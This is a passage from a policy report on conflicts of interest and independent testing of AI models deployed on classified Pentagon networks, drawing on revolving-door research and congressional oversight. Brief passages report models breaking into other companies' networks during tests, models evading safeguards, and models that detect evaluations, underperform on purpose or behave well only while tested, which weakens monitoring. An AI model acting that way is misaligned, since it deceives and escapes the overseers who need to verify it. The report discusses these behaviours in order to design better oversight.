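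This exemption becomes more important after the prototype stage. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* explains that Congress allowed the Pentagon to turn a successful prototype into a production deal without another competition. A developer could therefore win the larger contract by meeting a definition of success that its own engineers helped to write. The Pentagon made about 1,700 other transaction awards of all kinds in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. The 2024 awards were worth more than $18 billion, including about $2.2 billion for production deals that followed a prototype. Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's chief buyer under President Obama, encouraged their use in some cases but told the Bulletin that they carry "a potential for abuse".

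A separate criminal law bars federal officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own finances, whatever the kind of agreement. Vendor engineers are not federal officials, so the law does not cover them, even though they have the most obvious financial interest of anyone in the office.

### Should vendors forecast their own risks?

The 2025 agreements also ask the developers to forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that this is a conflict of interest and a "subversion of democratic processes", because companies would be judging risks that can cost lives. She said their forecasts so far had offered little evidence and stressed risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race or speculative threats to human existence. Warnings about an arms race give buyers a reason to buy more AI quickly, whereas they would have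 reason to buy less if warned that a model confuses similar place names.

Khlaaf also pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during tests. She doubted these developers were fit to help build safeguards.

The stated justification in the agreements is that the developers have "advanced risk forecasting tradecraft" and know what the next models will do. The Pentagon's record supports the claim that it needs help. Toh and Ayoub report that when the Defense Innovation Unit reviewed how its vendors were following its responsible AI guidelines in 2022, it found that it lacked the people and tools to check and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor". But the same review also supports Khlaaf, because the vendors tended to leave out sensitive information and even basic details of how their algorithms worked.

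Khlaaf's objection is strongest when a vendor ranks the risks or decides which ones are acceptable, and weaker when an agency only asks the vendor for a forecast. The break-ins became public partly because the developers disclosed them, so companies do sometimes report embarrassing failures. An agency can also make forecasts harder to slant by asking for predictions it can check, rather than general warnings about an arms race, which it could never score. A developer might state in January that its next model will drop source warnings in fewer than 5% of summaries, and government or outside testers could measure the rate in June. After several rounds, officials would know how far to trust that developer's forecasts.

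### Four ways a job can influence an official

No one has measured the effects of conflicts of interest among embedded AI staff, because these conflicts are too new and too secret. The closest research is on the revolving door, the movement of people between a government body and the companies it buys from or regulates. Researchers have proposed several ways such a move could influence someone's work.

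An official may do favours for a company in the hope of a job. Darleen Druyun, a senior Air Force procurement official, went to prison for nine months after pleading guilty to a corruption felony over an inflated aircraft lease with Boeing, her future employer. Even without a deal, an official can favour companies that might be hiring by taking care not to annoy them.

The hope of a job can also make an official stricter. A company that wants someone who understands the rules may prefer the official who enforced them most skilfully, so ambitious officials have a reason to demonstrate that skill.

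People may also come to share a company's outlook without thinking about jobs. An article in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, describes how lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, deal constantly with lawyers for the companies they investigate but rarely meet lawyers for investors suing the same companies. The SEC lawyers may therefore absorb the defence lawyers' scepticism about such lawsuits. An official who works beside a vendor's engineer every day could similarly start to see a fault as the vendor sees it.

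Finally, a company may hire a former official for their expertise, such as knowing how to write a bid that meets the rules. The company should then benefit after the move, whereas any favours from the official should appear before it.

### Patent examiners and SEC lawyers

The clearest evidence of favours comes from the US patent office, whose examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Many leave after a few years for better-paid jobs at the law firms that file applications. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked about a million applications decided between 2001 and 2015 to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired some of those examiners.

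Patent examiners granted patents to their future employers 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often than to other firms, an increase of 12.6% to 17.6%. The lowest estimate compares how the same examiner treated different firms, so it does not merely reflect lenient examiners being more likely to leave. Examiners also could not help a firm by choosing its easiest applications, because the patent office assigns applications almost at random within each technical field.

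Examiners also granted patents more often to other firms that might have hired them. Firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer had grant rates 6.2% to 11% higher. The bias towards future employers was greater in years when firms were hiring more examiners, which suggests that job prospects influenced the decisions. The extra patents also seem to have been of lower quality, since later patents cited those granted to a future employer 21% to 27% less often.

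The SEC's lawyers showed nearly the opposite pattern. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% left for private law firms. Those who joined firms that often defended clients against the SEC had been tougher while in government.

The researchers ranked firms by how many of the sample's SEC cases each had defended. Compared with a typical firm, one three-quarters of the way up the ranking was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and the SEC was 7.4% more likely to charge the chief executive. Firms that had defended more cases apparently wanted lawyers who had shown they could win.

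On some measures, however, enforcement was weaker when a lawyer bound for a specialist firm worked in Washington, or when the new firm already employed many former SEC staff. The study also covers only cases that the SEC brought, so it would not include an investigation that a lawyer dropped as a favour to a company.

The two workplaces differ in ways that may explain the results. A lawsuit against a large company is public, and a lawyer who wins it gains a reputation. Few people besides the firm that filed the application notice a patent examiner's decision, and supervisors mostly approve what examiners send them. A classified AI office is more like the patent office. An official who rejects a faulty update can't publicize it, and the outsiders most likely to know about it work for the vendor. Officials there probably have less incentive than the lawyers to impress employers by being strict.

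### Bankers, credit analysts and defence contractors

In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) looked for signs that banks reward lenient regulators with jobs. They used online CVs to trace the careers of more than 35,000 current and former bank regulators, and compared states and periods with more or less enforcement. More people moved both into and out of regulation when enforcement was intense. If banks were mainly rewarding leniency, one would expect more departures when enforcement was lax.

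The researchers favour an explanation they call "regulatory schooling", in which people learn complicated rules in government and then sell that knowledge. But the study measures the movement of workers and does not estimate how leniently any regulator treated a future employer. A few corrupt bargains could exist without changing the overall pattern.

Studies of credit analysts, who rate how likely borrowers are to repay, suggest that companies can reward both skill and favours. Tabakovic and Wollmann summarise work by Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, who found that analysts gave higher ratings to companies they later joined. The effect was modest, about 10% of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings vary). Elisabeth Kempf tracked 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and found that investment banks generally hired the more accurate ones. But an analyst who had been lenient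 towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there.

*Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies* (Emery and Faccio, 2025), the broadest study of government purchasing, finds more evidence of expertise than of favours, but the expertise was expensive for taxpayers. The study examined the careers of 420,153 people in top posts at 12,869 companies between 2000 and 2018, looking for earlier jobs at 187 federal agencies. When a company appointed someone who had left an agency within the past two years, its chance of winning a contract from that agency in a given year was between 74% and 87% higher than in the period three or more years before the appointment.

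ProMarket's *New Research Shows the Revolving Door Costs Taxpayers Billions* (2025) concludes from the increase after the appointment that companies mostly hire former officials for help in dealing with agencies. However, companies were also 75% more likely to win a contract in the year before the appointment, which could reflect a favour or a decision to hire someone to carry out the new contract.

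After these appointments, companies were more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, and when they did, the price increases were 24% larger. The pattern was concentrated in simpler contracts, so the complexity of the work does not explain it. An official who knows how an agency buys may also know how to get more money from it later.

Investors seem to think Pentagon connections are valuable. Luechinger and Moser (2014), in *The value of the revolving door*, studied all Senate-confirmed Defense Department appointees under six administrations. Shares in companies with links to an appointee rose more than expected when the appointment became public. The rise shows that investors expected these companies to benefit, but not whether they expected favours, better information or simply a Pentagon that understood the industry.

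### How many defence officials move

GAO's *Post-Government Employment Restrictions* (2021) gives the most recent official count in this research. GAO matched Pentagon personnel records with tax records and found that 14 large contractors employed 1,718 former senior or acquisition officials in 2019, all of whom had left the department between 2014 and 2019. *1,700 Former Acquisition Officials Moved on to Defense Contractors, Report Finds* (2021) divides the total into 1,616 acquisition officials and 102 generals, admirals or senior civilians.

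Those 1,718 people were about 1.7% of the 100,660 such officials who had left. The percentage would be higher if it included smaller contractors, consultancies and investment firms. An earlier GAO report found 2,435 former officials at 52 contractors in 2006. It estimated that at least 422 could have been working on contracts related to their old agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had handled as officials. GAO looked at far fewer companies in the later report, so its lower total doesn't show a decline.

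Neither count is very informative about AI developers. GAO chose the 14 companies for the size of their defence contracts in 2019, before Anthropic existed. A count for AI would need to include people who moved in either direction and engineers who never changed employer.

### What carries over to embedded staff

Most of these studies follow people who leave one employer for another. An embedded engineer serves two organisations at once, so the studies are only indirect evidence about the engineer. They are more directly relevant to the officials who work with the engineer.

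| Person | Who pays them | Likely source of bias | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who may want a job with the vendor | The government | Hope of a future salary | Patent examiners, in Tabakovic and Wollmann |
| Official who used to work for the vendor | The government | Old habits, friendships or remaining shares | SEC lawyers hired from law firms, in deHaan and colleagues |
| Embedded engineer | The vendor | Present salary and career | Boeing staff who made findings for the government |
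| Technology executive who is also a reserve officer | Both | Present company and its shares | No close match |

A government official who reviews an engineer's proposed changes is in much the same position as a patent examiner. The official deals repeatedly with one company, may earn far more by joining it, and can help it without anyone outside noticing. AI developers are also hiring heavily, and patent examiners were most lenient when firms were doing so. But the 8.5 percentage point difference in approvals among patent examiners won't necessarily apply to officials who want to leave for a vendor, because they may have to use a faulty model soon after approving it, whereas a patent examiner is deciding about someone else's invention.

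Former vendor staff who join an agency seem less worrying, though the evidence is limited. deHaan and colleagues examined 195 lawyer-case pairings and found no systematic difference between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and the rest. Research on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates broadcasting, is divided. Emery and Faccio cite a 1979 study that linked commissioners from the industry to decisions in its favour, and a 1986 study that found commissioners' backgrounds unimportant in explaining their votes.

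The embedded engineer's incentive is more certain than a patent examiner's, because the engineer knows who decides on promotions while the examiner has to guess who might offer a job. But officials also know about the engineer's interest and can allow for it when they hear advice, which is harder to do with a colleague's private hope of joining the same company. An agency that watches only the engineer could miss that second conflict, which is the one the patent research is about.

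### Exchange schemes

The Pentagon has also sent selected military officers to work at private companies for a year, a practice that goes back nearly three decades, according to Jacobin's *The Publicly Funded Defense Contractor Revolving Door* (2024). The government pays for these placements, which are the reverse of embedding a vendor's engineer in an agency. The officers report back to the department afterwards. Jacobin, a socialist magazine, argues that this lets companies pass off lobbying as policy advice at the highest levels.

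The criticism is plausible, since a year working at a company could easily change an officer's outlook. The officer may also come back better at recognising an inflated price or an unrealistic promise. An agency could learn which effect is larger by comparing the officers' later recommendations with those of similar colleagues who stayed at the agency, though the officers it selects for such schemes may already differ from their colleagues.

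"War Force", the Pentagon's new scheme for technologists, brings young people into government for two years. The announcement promised them access to "policymaking and national-scale impact", Tucker reported in June 2026. Because they will work for the government, they could reduce the Pentagon's reliance on vendors' engineers. But many will be looking for their next job by the second year, and AI developers are obvious employers. Like junior patent examiners, the recruits will have short government careers and well-paid alternatives outside. The Pentagon could let them build tools and run tests for the full two years, but give the final say on a supplier to someone who isn't about to leave.

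Some technology executives now also serve in the military. In June 2025 the Army swore in four as part-time reserve officers in its Executive Innovation Corps: Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Army would bar them from sharing information with their companies and from working on projects that could benefit them financially.

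That restriction works better for particular contracts than for general advice, because a recommendation that the Army buy more commercial software could benefit Palantir without naming it. In 2023, before joining the reserve, Sankar told a Senate subcommittee that the Pentagon should become more comfortable with other transaction agreements. Such advice may be sound, but many companies in the industry gain if the Army follows it. The Army could publish the subjects on which the four officers advise, even if it keeps the advice secret.

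### Do cooling-off periods work?

A cooling-off period makes a former official wait before taking certain jobs or contacting old colleagues on a company's behalf. GAO describes a 1996 law that bars certain former officials from accepting pay from particular contractors for a year. Another law requires some officials to get a written ethics opinion before accepting pay from a contractor within two years of leaving government.

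The best evidence for these restrictions comes from state insurance commissioners, 38% of whom went into the insurance industry after their terms ended between 2000 and 2018. Emery and Faccio summarise a study by Ana-Maria Tenekedjieva, who found that commissioners were lenient before moving to the industry and that laws restricting such moves led to stricter oversight. Her study comes closer to testing the restrictions than anything in the defence research, though an insurance commissioner has far more personal authority than most Pentagon officials.

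Emery and Faccio found that companies gained no advantage in winning contracts from people who had been out of government for more than two years. This seems to support a two-year wait, but half of those people had been out for 14 years or more. They may have long since lost touch with their agencies, so the result doesn't show what would happen if everyone waited exactly two years.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Tabakovic and Wollmann caution that their findings do not justify a cooling-off period on their own, since it might discourage talented people from becoming examiners. Banking regulators already find it harder to keep staff. Chicago Booth's *How "Revolving Doors" between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* reports that 88% of those who started in 1988 were still in regulation three years later, compared with 64% of those who started in 2008. The Pentagon's shortage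 of AI specialists makes this a serious objection to restrictions.

Waiting periods can also leave a former official's most useful service unrestricted. When Robert Khuzami, the SEC's former enforcement chief, joined the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, he could not appear before the agency for a year, but he could still advise colleagues behind the scenes, as POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out.

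A one-year wait would make much of an official's knowledge of particular AI models obsolete, but their friendships and knowledge of how an office makes decisions would keep more of their value. The wait would not stop embedded engineers from returning to their company's headquarters and helping with a bid within days. An agency would have to address that in the contract. It could bar engineers who have seen a competitor's test results from working on related bids for a year and, for a similar period, bar the vendor from offering jobs to the officials who approve its models.

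### Recusal and rotation

Recusal means staying out of a decision in which one has an interest. Federal ethics rules generally expect officials who come from industry to avoid matters involving a former employer for their first year, unless the agency authorizes them to take part. The SEC results on lawyers from private firms don't test recusal, because they include no comparison between lawyers who recused themselves and lawyers who didn't.

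Embedded engineers cannot fully recuse themselves, because their whole job concerns their employer's product. Partial recusal is more practical. In the earlier example of typed and scanned reports, the engineer could explain why scans cause trouble and suggest ways to test them, while a government employee chose the mix of questions, kept them secret and scored the answers. If the mix matched the office's work, the test would reveal the 83% score. This would take perhaps a few days of the government employee's time, which is little compared with months of unreliable summaries.

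Rotation replaces people before they become too close to those they work with. Some of the best evidence comes from banking. Andrew Hertzberg, Jose Maria Liberti and Daniel Paravisini, in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2010), studied a bank that regularly moved its loan officers to different borrowers. When officers expected to hand over a borrower soon, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. The researchers' explanation is that admitting a problem harms an officer's career less than having a successor expose it.

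An embedded engineer might respond in the same way, but only if the successor has a reason to expose the problem. A replacement from the same company may prefer to fix a fault quietly and protect a colleague. With rotation, an office would also lose someone who knows its work, and cleared replacements are scarce. An agency could get much of the benefit by leaving the engineer in place and regularly changing the government employee who reviews the engineer's work. Each new reviewer would start by rerunning a sample of old tests, on a date the engineer knows in advance.

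## Independent testing and oversight of classified AI

Rotating government reviewers helps only if each new reviewer can report bad news without being punished for it. An official whose boss wants a model running quickly may find reporting problems as hard as the vendor's engineer does. An independent evaluator is a tester whose appointment, pay and career do not depend on the vendor or on the office that wants the system fielded.

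### Five tests of independence

Five questions help show how close a body comes to that standard: who appoints the evaluator, who pays, what the evaluator may examine, whom they may tell, and whether they can stop a deployment. The table gives the formal answers for eight bodies that test or oversee AI, or could.

| Body | Who appoints its head | Who pays | What it may examine | Whom it may tell | Can it stop a deployment? |
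|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's operational test office | President, with Senate approval | Pentagon | Tests of the weapon programmes on its list | Defence secretary and Congress; the public through unclassified reports | It can hold up full production of a major weapon, but probably not an AI model |
| Chief Digital and AI Office | Pentagon leaders | Pentagon | The Pentagon's AI systems | Pentagon leaders; Congress in briefings | Only for projects it runs |
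| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Models that developers agree to submit | Government and the developer; sometimes the public | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | UK government | UK government | Models that developers agree to submit | UK government and the developer; often the public | No |
| Pentagon's inspector general | President, with Senate approval | Pentagon | Nearly all Pentagon records, unless the secretary blocks an inquiry on security grounds | Defence secretary and Congress; often the public | No |
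| Government Accountability Office | President, with Senate approval | Congress | Most federal records, with weaker access to intelligence work | Congress; often the public | No |
| Congressional committees | Voters and party leaders | Congress | Whatever the Pentagon shares or a subpoena obtains | Other members; the public if the material is unclassified | Only by passing a law or withholding money |
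| Private auditors | The company | The company | Whatever the contract and their clearances allow | The company and anyone the contract names | No, but they can refuse to approve |

None of the eight does well on all five questions. GAO is largely independent of both the vendor and the Pentagon, but it can only recommend. According to its July 2026 letter, *Priority Open Recommendations*, federal agencies had carried out 77% of the recommendations it made five years earlier. That is a respectable record, but an AI developer may replace its models a dozen times in five years. GAO had only an acting head when it sent the letter, and Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* describes GAO's relationship with the Trump administration as "rocky".

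The Chief Digital and AI Office knows much more about the models, but it signed the 2025 agreements with four developers, so when it tests their products it is also judging its own purchases.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which replaced the US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, is in the Commerce Department, outside the Pentagon, as CGTN (2026) reported. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) explains that officials wanted to understand the security implications before the models reached the market. At that stage no agency has added its own instructions and documents, so the centre could find that a model is good at hacking, but not that one intelligence office's version omits source warnings. The UK institute has the same limitation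 and no known role in American classified deployments.

An inspector general can examine one programme in detail. In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general audited the Army's augmented-reality headset, a Microsoft contract worth up to $22 billion, and found that officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the device. A congressman later disclosed that most of the soldiers who tried it reported at least one physical impairment, as Toh and Ayoub recount. The programme had cost about $1.5 billion by then.

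Whoever can appoint an official can usually dismiss them too. In January 2025, President Trump fired the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge ruled the firings unlawful that September but did not reinstate anyone.

### The 2025 cuts to the operational test office

The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, has the strongest legal claim to independence of any Pentagon office. Congress created the office in 1983 after a series of weapons scandals, including rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun that failed its tests, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). In operational tests, ordinary troops use a system under realistic conditions, unlike in demonstrations, where the manufacturer chooses the users and conditions. AI tools should be tested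 the same way, by tired analysts working with badly scanned documents and too little time.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) calls some of the office's functions "redundant" and says an internal study recommended a staff of 30 civilians. Hegseth expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

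Sources differ on how many people the office had before the order. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's count of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. A defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. The figures by area in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 civilian posts before the order, 30 just afterwards and 45 in January 2026. On any of these counts, the office lost more than 60% of its civilian posts or staff and then regained some. The team that assesses cyber security, probably the closest to AI work, went from 10 posts to 5 and then back to 9. The land warfare team went from 19 to 4 and recovered only to 5.

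The office also cut the number of programmes it oversees from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some of the dropped programmes had ended or merged, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, or programmes in unfamiliar fields, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults.

Two other effects of the order matter particularly for classified systems. The order ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research centre that holds the office's test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months. Staff also lost some of the secure workspace that cleared testers need to read classified results.

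Restoring the old staff would not by itself ensure that AI models are independently tested. The office oversees weapon programmes, and a general-purpose model acquired through a prototype agreement may never appear on its list. Even among weapon programmes, it was overseeing only 15 of the Pentagon's roughly 110 fast-track efforts in February 2026, and its staff worried that the armed services might choose the fast track to avoid testing. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track efforts and classified programmes.

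Heidy Khlaaf thinks the Pentagon adopted AI too quickly for proper testing. In comments reproduced by the AI Now Institute, she said that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the Pentagon took over its four 2025 agreements. However, the Pentagon could still have tested the models after awarding the agreements and before deploying them. Khlaaf accepts that some research projects need no such assessment, but points out that the Pentagon announced these agreements as addressing critical national security challenges. Her broader point, that someone other than the seller should verify the seller's claims, has been a principle of military testing for decades.

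By the end of July 2026 the test office had removed its annual reports from public view. Defense News (2026) reported that readers now need a Defense Department access card. An official said that adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. The worry is reasonable, because a model can compare thousands of pages quickly. But foreign governments presumably have copies already, since the reports had been public for years. POGO also found that on 17 August the files were still on the same website for anyone who knew the addresses. The law requires an unclassified version for Congress, and Senator Warren's office argues that Congress has always intended the public to see one too.

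Congress has tried to protect the office. Section 904 of the defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to carry out its legal duties. In December 2025, GAO also made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's test policies. These included involving testers early and testing in repeated rounds, which would both suit AI. According to GAO, the Pentagon fully agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. Eight months later, Warren's office wrote that the Pentagon had acted on none of them.

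### The AI assessments Congress has ordered

*The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) analyses the main provisions of the same defence act, which also deals with AI directly. Section 1533 told the Pentagon to set up a team by June 2026 to write a standard method for assessing AI models. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. A developer that releases a model every three months would release about eight between the act's passage and the last deadline.

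Until June 2027, offices may go on adopting models for classified work without the common standard that Congress ordered. Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing so that they could adopt the newest models quickly. That period ended in early October, eight months before the assessment method is due. Hegseth's January strategy includes the line "speed wins" and ranks the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment".

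The head of the Chief Digital and AI Office leads the section 1533 team, so the team does not meet the appointment criterion for independence. The act also lets the team decide what counts as good performance. Basumallik and colleagues think Congress was right not to set technical thresholds that would soon be out of date, but wrong to leave terms such as "governance structures" undefined.

The act defines a major system as one with at least 500 users a year in the department. This definition includes the Pentagon's general AI platform, but it could exclude a tool that 40 people use to choose targets. It also excludes systems still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues warn that the most powerful models may have few users, and that the act is unclear about how the Pentagon will assess them. A threshold based on the harm a wrong answer could do would be harder to administer, but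 it would cover the targeting tool.

Section 1535 creates a steering committee of senior officials to prepare the Pentagon for much more advanced AI. Its report is due on 31 January 2027. The committee has no staff or budget of its own and only has to meet once every three months. By the end of June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating it, there was no public sign that it existed, though the act does not require an announcement. Section 1513 calls for security standards for AI contractors that cover insider threats and tampering.

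Congress is considering more rules for fiscal year 2027. Just Security reports that five senators introduced bills on military AI in May and June 2026. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon's policy already uses those words, but a statute would prevent the Pentagon from changing the requirement on its own. Negotiations over the final act were still going on in mid-November.

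A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand comes closer to addressing the problem of embedded staff. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill would require AI contractors with Pentagon deals worth at least $100 million to tell the department who has access to their model weights, and when a model has evaded its safeguards or acted without a prompt. They would have to report the theft of weights and similar incidents within 72 hours and serious model flaws within seven days, and certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

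The bill would give officials facts that they may now have to learn from the press. But the companies would report on themselves, and nobody would check the model's answers in a classified office. The threshold could also be a problem, because OpenAI's 2025 agreement would exceed it if the final text counts the contract's ceiling, but not if it counts the money the Pentagon initially committed.

### What secrecy does to oversight

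Much of what the public knows about faults in commercial AI comes from outsiders who were free to experiment with it. They can't experiment with a model that runs only on a classified network. Delaney and colleagues make a similar point about models that developers keep for internal use, which never undergo the outside attacks, audits and public scrutiny that follow a launch. A version that a developer builds only for national security users also misses this outside testing, even if millions of users are looking for mistakes in the commercial version.

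An agency can bring in outside testers, but each needs a clearance, a need-to-know and a secure room to work in. Few people have both a clearance and recent experience testing frontier models, and many of them work for the vendors.

Overseers also have trouble finding out which rules apply. Toh and Ayoub point out that the military keeps its lists of AI uses secret. A 2024 Biden administration memorandum let an agency's chief AI officer waive testing and other safeguards for a year at a time and renew the waiver indefinitely. No outside body checked whether agencies followed the memorandum. In 2019 the Pentagon disclosed that no weapon had ever needed to go through its senior review for autonomous systems, but in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true.

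The Intercept's lawsuit over the 2025 agreements shows how hard it is for outsiders to learn such things. With help from the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the outlet sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. The government justified its redactions by citing military secrecy and the companies' commercial confidentiality.

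The Intercept published its findings in September 2026, about 14 months after the companies signed the original agreements and nearly seven months after OpenAI's amendment for classified networks. OpenAI's oversight section was blacked out, so readers still could not tell what the company's embedded engineers may check. A lawsuit can reveal that an oversight clause exists but is a poor way to find out whether it works. Courts can force an agency to search its files and justify its redactions, but they rarely order the release of properly classified text.

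The public has no record of incidents involving classified AI. Delaney and colleagues note that California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and only 24 hours if someone could die imminently. But a developer can report only the failures it hears about, and an agency that quietly fixes a problem has no duty to warn other agencies.

A shared set of unclassified questions would give agencies a common scale for comparing their models at little risk, though it would not replace their secret tests. Suppose one agency's model scores 94% on its secret test and another agency's model scores 88% on its own. The first model may be better, or its test may be easier, and the agencies cannot tell which because neither can show the other its test. If both models also answered the same 200 unclassified questions and the second scored higher, officials would suspect that the gap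 in the secret scores came from the tests.

The Pentagon can disclose some information without revealing secrets. Section 1061 of the 2026 act requires it to tell Congress within 30 days of waiving its policy on autonomous weapons. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, with any secrets in an annex. The Pentagon could report serious AI faults in the same form, listing the model version, the kind of error and the number of offices affected.

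### Why one approval is not enough

A test applies to a particular model with particular instructions, documents and users, all of which can change after approval. In July 2025, days before the Pentagon announced its agreement with xAI, the company's public chatbot, Grok, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Khlaaf attributes this to a change xAI staff had made to Grok's standing instructions. A tester who had approved the same weights a week earlier would not have seen these responses.

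Faults can also appear when two approved products are used together. In a Navy exercise off California, sailors had trouble controlling drone boats from one company with software from another, and the Navy stopped for a safety review. The software company, Anduril, said it later fixed the problem. A language model connected to another company's document search could fail in the same way, even if each supplier could show that its own part had passed testing.

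Even if nothing changes after testing, a system that passes can still have a rare fault. Suppose a model invents a place name in one of every 1,000 summaries, at random. A test of 300 summaries would miss the fault about 74% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰), but an office that produces 10,000 summaries a day would get about ten with invented place names each day.

| Number of test summaries | Chance of missing the fault | Checking time at 5 minutes each |
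|---|---|---|
| 300 | 74% | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 37% | 83 hours |
| 3,000 | 5% | 250 hours |

The 300 tests are still worth doing because they would have about a 95% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 100 uses. An official who sees 300 clean results should conclude that the error rate is probably below 1%, and then ask whether 1% would be acceptable.

Testers do much better if they know where to look. If the invented names appear only in summaries of scanned tables, which make up 1% of the office's work, the error rate for those tables is 10%. Thirty tests on scanned tables would then miss the fault only about 4% of the time, slightly less often than 3,000 random tests would. The vendor is often the one who knows that scanned tables cause trouble. An independent tester should ask the vendor for a list of known weaknesses, then write questions about them that the vendor doesn't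 see.

This arithmetic assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in deployment. That assumption is getting weaker because recent models more often recognise when they are being tested. Delaney and colleagues describe two ways this could mislead an evaluator. A model may deliberately underperform to hide what it can do, or it may behave well during the test and pursue other goals afterwards. If a model recognises half of the 3,000 tests and makes no mistakes on those, only 1,500 tests are informative, and the chance of missing the fault rises from 5% to 22%. If it recognises every test, clean results are uninformative, however many there are.

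Even a model that isn't scheming may handle a neat, obviously artificial test question more carefully than one of the hundreds of untidy cables it processes in a day. Testers can reduce this difference by using copies of real past work.

Newer models are also harder to monitor in use. Testers have often read the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, but models can now solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and the reasoning they do write is a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Monitors therefore have to rely more on the model's actions and answers.

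An office therefore needs to test again whenever the model, its instructions, its documents or its task changes, and to check samples of real output between tests. Sampling real work avoids the problem of artificial tests, but it finds rare faults slowly. At 50 checks a day, an office would need about 60 days to reach 3,000 checks, and by then it would have produced 600,000 summaries, about 600 of them with an invented name.

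### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

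It is unclear whether the auditors will examine classified deployments. They would need clearances and the Pentagon's permission, and a company cannot grant either. A developer that has handed over a sealed model also has no logs from the classified network to show an auditor.

The accord also leaves out some relevant companies. Of the eight that the Pentagon approved for its classified networks in May, only Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are among the accord's six signatories. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and Reflection did not sign, and neither did Palantir, whose platform delivers many of the models to users.

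An auditor without a clearance could still check, at company headquarters, how the company trains the model version it sells to the government, who can copy the weights, and whether managers act when an embedded engineer reports a problem in unclassified terms. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight in the accord and reports that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

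The main weakness is that the companies choose and pay the auditors. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms as "police yourselves". An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Esther Duflo and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), suggests how much this could matter. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit even when actual emissions were higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

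The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show that payment alone made the difference. A smokestack is also easier to measure than a language model. But all of the experiment's changes would be possible for AI. The companies could pay into a fund, a government body outside the Pentagon could assign cleared auditors, and a second team could repeat a sample of the tests.

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

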